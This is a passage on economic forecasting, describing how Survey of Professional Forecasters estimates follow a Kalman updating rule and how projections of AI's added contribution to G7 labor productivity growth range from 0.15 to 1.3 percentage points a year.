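Williams finds that forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters have continued to follow the Kalman updating rule closely in the two decades since economists proposed it. If forecasters started with a long-run growth estimate of 1.5 percent and have since seen four years of 2.2 percent growth, the rule would now put their estimate at about 1.8 percent.

Projections of AI's own contribution vary far more. In a 2025 study cited by Brault and colleagues, Filippucci and colleagues project that AI will add between 0.15 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the G7 countries over the next decade. The low end would be almost impossible to detect in the national figures within that time, while the high end would be nearly as large as the shifts of 1973 and the 1990s.
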